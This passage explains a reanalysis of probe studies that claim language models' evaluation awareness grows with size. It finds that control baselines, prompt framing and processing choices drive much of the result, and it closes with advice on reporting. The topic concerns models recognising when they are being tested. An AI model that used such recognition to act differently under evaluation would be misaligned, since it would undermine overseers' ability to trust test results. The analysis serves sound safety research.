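Both counts are low but above zero. If Manek's directions were no better than the controls and the control scores followed a bell curve, each model would pass about 2% of the time. The chance of at least one of the four passing would then be about 9%, and of at least two, about 0.3%. These figures are rough because all four models share the same questions and test prompts. Noël doesn't claim that the probes measure nothing, and these results wouldn't support that claim.

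The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is also less certain than it looks. Noël scored Manek's released direction at 0.210, compared with the published 0.190. The 0.210 score is above one baseline and below the other. Rebuilding the direction from the questions gave 0.241 and 0.260, which are above both baselines. For the other three models, Noël's scores matched the published ones to within 0.002. Noël attributes the discrepancy to AUROC varying little across layers, which makes the best score sensitive to small differences in processing.

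Noël extended the comparison to refusal, using the harmful and harmless instructions from Arditi and colleagues. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, only three probes exceeded their baseline by two standard deviations. The differences from baseline ranged from −0.9 to +2.9 standard deviations, with a median of +1.8. A median that high would be surprising if the probes were typical control directions, so many of them probably carry some signal, even though the two-standard-deviation test is too weak to confirm it one model at a time. The refusal probes also had AUROCs close to 1, which left them little room to exceed a high baseline.

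The result also depends on which control is used. Noël built new evaluation-awareness directions for seven models and compared them with both kinds of control. Six of the seven scored below the average isotropic direction, but only three scored below the average shuffled-label direction. Noël treats the shuffled-label control as the main one because the isotropic baseline is somewhat too strict when only the best layer counts.

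### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Both studies built their directions from one set of questions. To test how much that choice matters, Noël used the 36 pairs of framings, each placed around identical task text. Each pair gave a direction for each of four Qwen2.5 models, and Noël scored every direction on stages_oversight.

The next table shows three of the 36, all using the evaluation framing with live supervisors. They differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

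| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Evaluation awareness would appear to grow with model size under the first framing and shrink under the third. Across all 36 framings, the correlation with size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 framings and negative for 15. Noël concludes that the choice of framing alone could produce the disagreement between Manek's results and those of Chaudhary and colleagues.

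We can't tell from the range alone whether framing has an effect, because correlations computed from only four models vary widely by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve and are unrelated to model size, each correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the highest of 36 independent correlations would average about 0.95.

Noël split the test prompts into two halves and calculated the slope of score against size in each. Over 20 such splits, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of prompts. A framing that gives an upward slope on some test prompts therefore tends to give one on others, so the slopes aren't just sampling noise.

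The slopes may still reflect quirks of these four models more than any effect of size. In the second row of the table, the score rises to 0.247 at 3 billion parameters and then drops to 0.130 at 7 billion. A jump like that can repeat on new prompts without being part of a trend. Such quirks are much less likely to produce a correlation of 0.600 across the 15 models that Chaudhary and colleagues tested than across four. The experiment shows that framing can reverse a trend within a small family of models, but it doesn't show that framing would reverse the trend Chaudhary and colleagues found.

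The models' rankings under different framings are also nearly unrelated. The smallest model scored highest under 11 framings and the largest under 14, while an even split among the four models would be nine each. Noël measures agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.066, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.04 between two framings.

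### Why more test prompts don't help

Noël also separated the variance in the scores by source. Differences between models that hold across framings, which a comparison of models is meant to find, accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the four-model design. A much larger part came from models reacting differently to particular framings, as when one framing raises the 3B score and lowers the 7B score.

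The reliability coefficient expresses how far such a comparison can be trusted. It is the share of the observed variance between models that reflects lasting differences between them, and would therefore reappear with new framings and new test prompts. Noël's formula is

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_framing/k + V_item/n + V_rest/(k × n))

where k is the number of framings and n the number of groups of test prompts. V_model is the variance of the lasting differences between models. V_framing is the variance from models reacting differently to framings, V_item is the same for test prompts, and V_rest is what remains. A value of 0.80 is the conventional target.

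Suppose V_model is 1, V_framing is 4, and V_item and V_rest are both 40. With one framing and n = 400 test prompts, the reliability is 0.192. Using ten times as many prompts raises it only to 0.199, because V_framing is still divided by one. Using ten framings with the original prompts raises it to 0.66. Testing more prompts under the same framing estimates that framing's effect more precisely but doesn't average it out.

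Noël repeated the analysis on two other model families, with these results for a single framing:

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

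The model's share is small in all three families, and in each one the correlation between score and model size is positive under some framings and negative under others. But the families differ a lot in how evenly the framings split. In OLMo-2, scores rise with model size under 30 of the 36 framings, so a researcher who picked one at random would usually find a positive correlation.

The number of framings a researcher needs also varies. About ten would reach a reliability of 0.80 in OLMo-2. For Qwen2.5, Noël gives about nine, but only by assuming that the models differ as much as the published scores imply. With the differences Noël measured in Qwen2.5, reliability levels off at 0.541 however many framings the researcher adds, because the models also react differently to the test prompts. By the formula, reaching 0.80 would then take more than three times as many test prompts as well as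 a very large number of framings, so more prompts help only once there are enough framings.

Framings made by pairing a few texts in many ways are not independent. Noël's 36 framings contain only six evaluation texts and six ordinary-use texts, so they share most of their wording with one another. Treating them as independent would have raised the estimated reliability from 0.257 to 0.629.

All these estimates depend on very few models. The standard error of a variance estimated from four values is about 82% of the variance, so the 0.8% could easily be several times too low or too high. The largest Qwen2.5 model is also only 14 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 260 times for the models of Chaudhary and colleagues. If awareness does grow with size, a wider range of sizes would probably increase the share of variance due to the model.

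The result can depend heavily on which models are included. When Noël added SmolLM2, a family of three small models, the reliability of comparisons across families rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because every SmolLM2 model has fewer than 2 billion parameters, so a difference in size looks like a difference between families. That reasoning is sound, but such a large change also makes the lower figure hard to trust as a general estimate.

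The work is a preprint by a single author, Noël, who used an automated research agent throughout the analysis. Noël openly reports several reversals. The split-half test originally required the sign of the slope to agree in 75% of cases, but it agreed in 70%. Noël then switched to a criterion that the data met, recognized having chosen it after seeing the results, and went back to judging the correlation between slopes. These disclosures make the analysis easier to check, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

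### Subtracting the baseline doesn't fix the score

An obvious remedy is to subtract the baseline from each score and divide the result by the spread of the control scores. When Noël tried this on seven models, the model's share of variance rose from 4.6% to 23.8%, and reliability rose from 0.123 to 0.484.

But the corrected scores of the four Qwen2.5 models averaged +0.85, +0.68, −0.36 and −0.28 standard deviations, so two of the models scored below the average control direction. A ranking of these models would partly reflect how far their probes fall short of a random direction, which doesn't help measure evaluation awareness even if the ranking is consistent. The baseline may also contribute to the consistency. If each model's baseline is similar under every framing, subtracting it creates a stable difference between models even when the probes contribute none.

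The low scores could also be a fault of the test prompts. Noël's framings surround identical tasks, so the resulting directions are unlikely to track the multiple-choice format that distinguishes the two halves of stages_oversight. A direction that captured evaluation awareness perfectly but ignored format might therefore score poorly on those prompts. Noël scored every direction on the same split, so the results can't rule out this explanation.

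### The correlation that survived

For the 15 models of Chaudhary and colleagues, Noël could correct only for choosing the best layer. Larger models usually have more layers, so this choice could inflate their scores more. The score expected from this selection alone was 30% of the published score in the median model, but it hardly increased with model size (a correlation of 0.146). Subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size from 0.600 to 0.561, so larger models still tended to score higher.

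This test is much milder than the one applied to Manek's scores, in which control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published values. Running the stricter test on all 15 models would require their contrast prompts and new activations from models with up to 70 billion parameters.

A high baseline wouldn't necessarily remove the correlation with model size. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so the baseline itself would have to grow with model size to explain it. Even if the correlation survived, it could still mean that larger models separate multiple-choice questions from ordinary requests more cleanly along the probe's direction.

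Noël also found that two of the released score files have their layers and test items in swapped positions compared with the others. Whether the published relationship with size is positive or negative depends on which arrangement is correct. Noël takes no position on this and therefore bases the argument about the sign on the new framings rather than the released files.

Excluding Qwen also affects the correlation. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* leaves Qwen out of its main analysis because the smaller models scored unusually high. It links those scores to reports that Qwen models were trained on benchmark data. Under Noël's framings, the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones in 18 of 36 cases. Contamination should raise a model's score under any framing, so the high scores that led to the exclusion don't show that contamination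 was the cause.

Manek tested directly for contamination by giving the models the first 60% of a question. Their continuations had little in common with the real text, and Qwen did no better than the other families. All 11 models also predicted the stages_oversight prompts less accurately than comparison prompts from the same benchmark, the opposite of what memorization would produce. Noël accepts the second result with reservations, because the two sets of prompts differ in format, which also affects how predictable a text is.

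### Other evidence and the missing replies

*Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, an informal experiment with different models, supports the point about prompts. It examined an instruction that tells the model to guess whether a text comes from testing or deployment. According to the write-up, Nguyen and colleagues included this instruction only when building the probe, while Chaudhary and colleagues also included it when scoring the test prompts.

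Adding the instruction while building the probe lowered the AUROC for Gemma 3 1B. For Gemma 3 4B, it raised the AUROC substantially and moved the best layer from the first to a late one. A single instruction can therefore change whether the larger model appears more aware than the smaller one.

Chaudhary and colleagues got substantially different AUROCs when they ran one model, GPT-OSS-20B, with three chat templates. They concluded that the wrong template hides a model's true awareness, and they kept the developer's default, which gave the highest peak AUROC. The result also fits Noël's view that the score partly reflects the prompt.

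*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reached a related conclusion by partly controlling prompt format and genre. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured formats typical of benchmarks and failed to generalize across free-form prompts.

None of this settles whether larger models are better at recognizing tests. Nayan and colleagues studied that question using the models' behaviour instead of probes, and found that the AUROC for detecting evaluations rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Chaudhary and colleagues reported a trend in the same direction, but a model's size seems to matter less than its training.

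Noël contacted both groups about the swapped files. Neither seems to have published a reply to the reanalysis. The closest thing to a reply is a 2026 paper by Singh and Chaudhary, which shares an author with the 2025 study. It still uses the highest AUROC to choose the layers for its interventions. For Gemma 3 4B, AUROC peaks at 0.75 at layer 13, while layers 12 and 14 both score 0.44. Activations usually change gradually from layer to layer, so such an isolated peak would be worth checking against a random-direction baseline.

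### Noël's advice for reporting scores

Noël recommends publishing the score for every framing a researcher builds, since averaging them hides the largest source of variation. Noël also recommends reporting each score alongside that of a content-free direction, using the same rules for pooling, folding and choosing layers, and expressing the difference between the two in standard deviations of the control scores.

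The last recommendation is to state every processing choice, even those that seem minor. To reproduce Manek's numbers, Noël had to work out which tokens to drop, how to encode line breaks and whether to shorten long prompts. During Noël's own project, saving the prompts to a spreadsheet-style file changed the invisible line-ending characters. The models then split the text into different tokens, and one of the main results changed sign.
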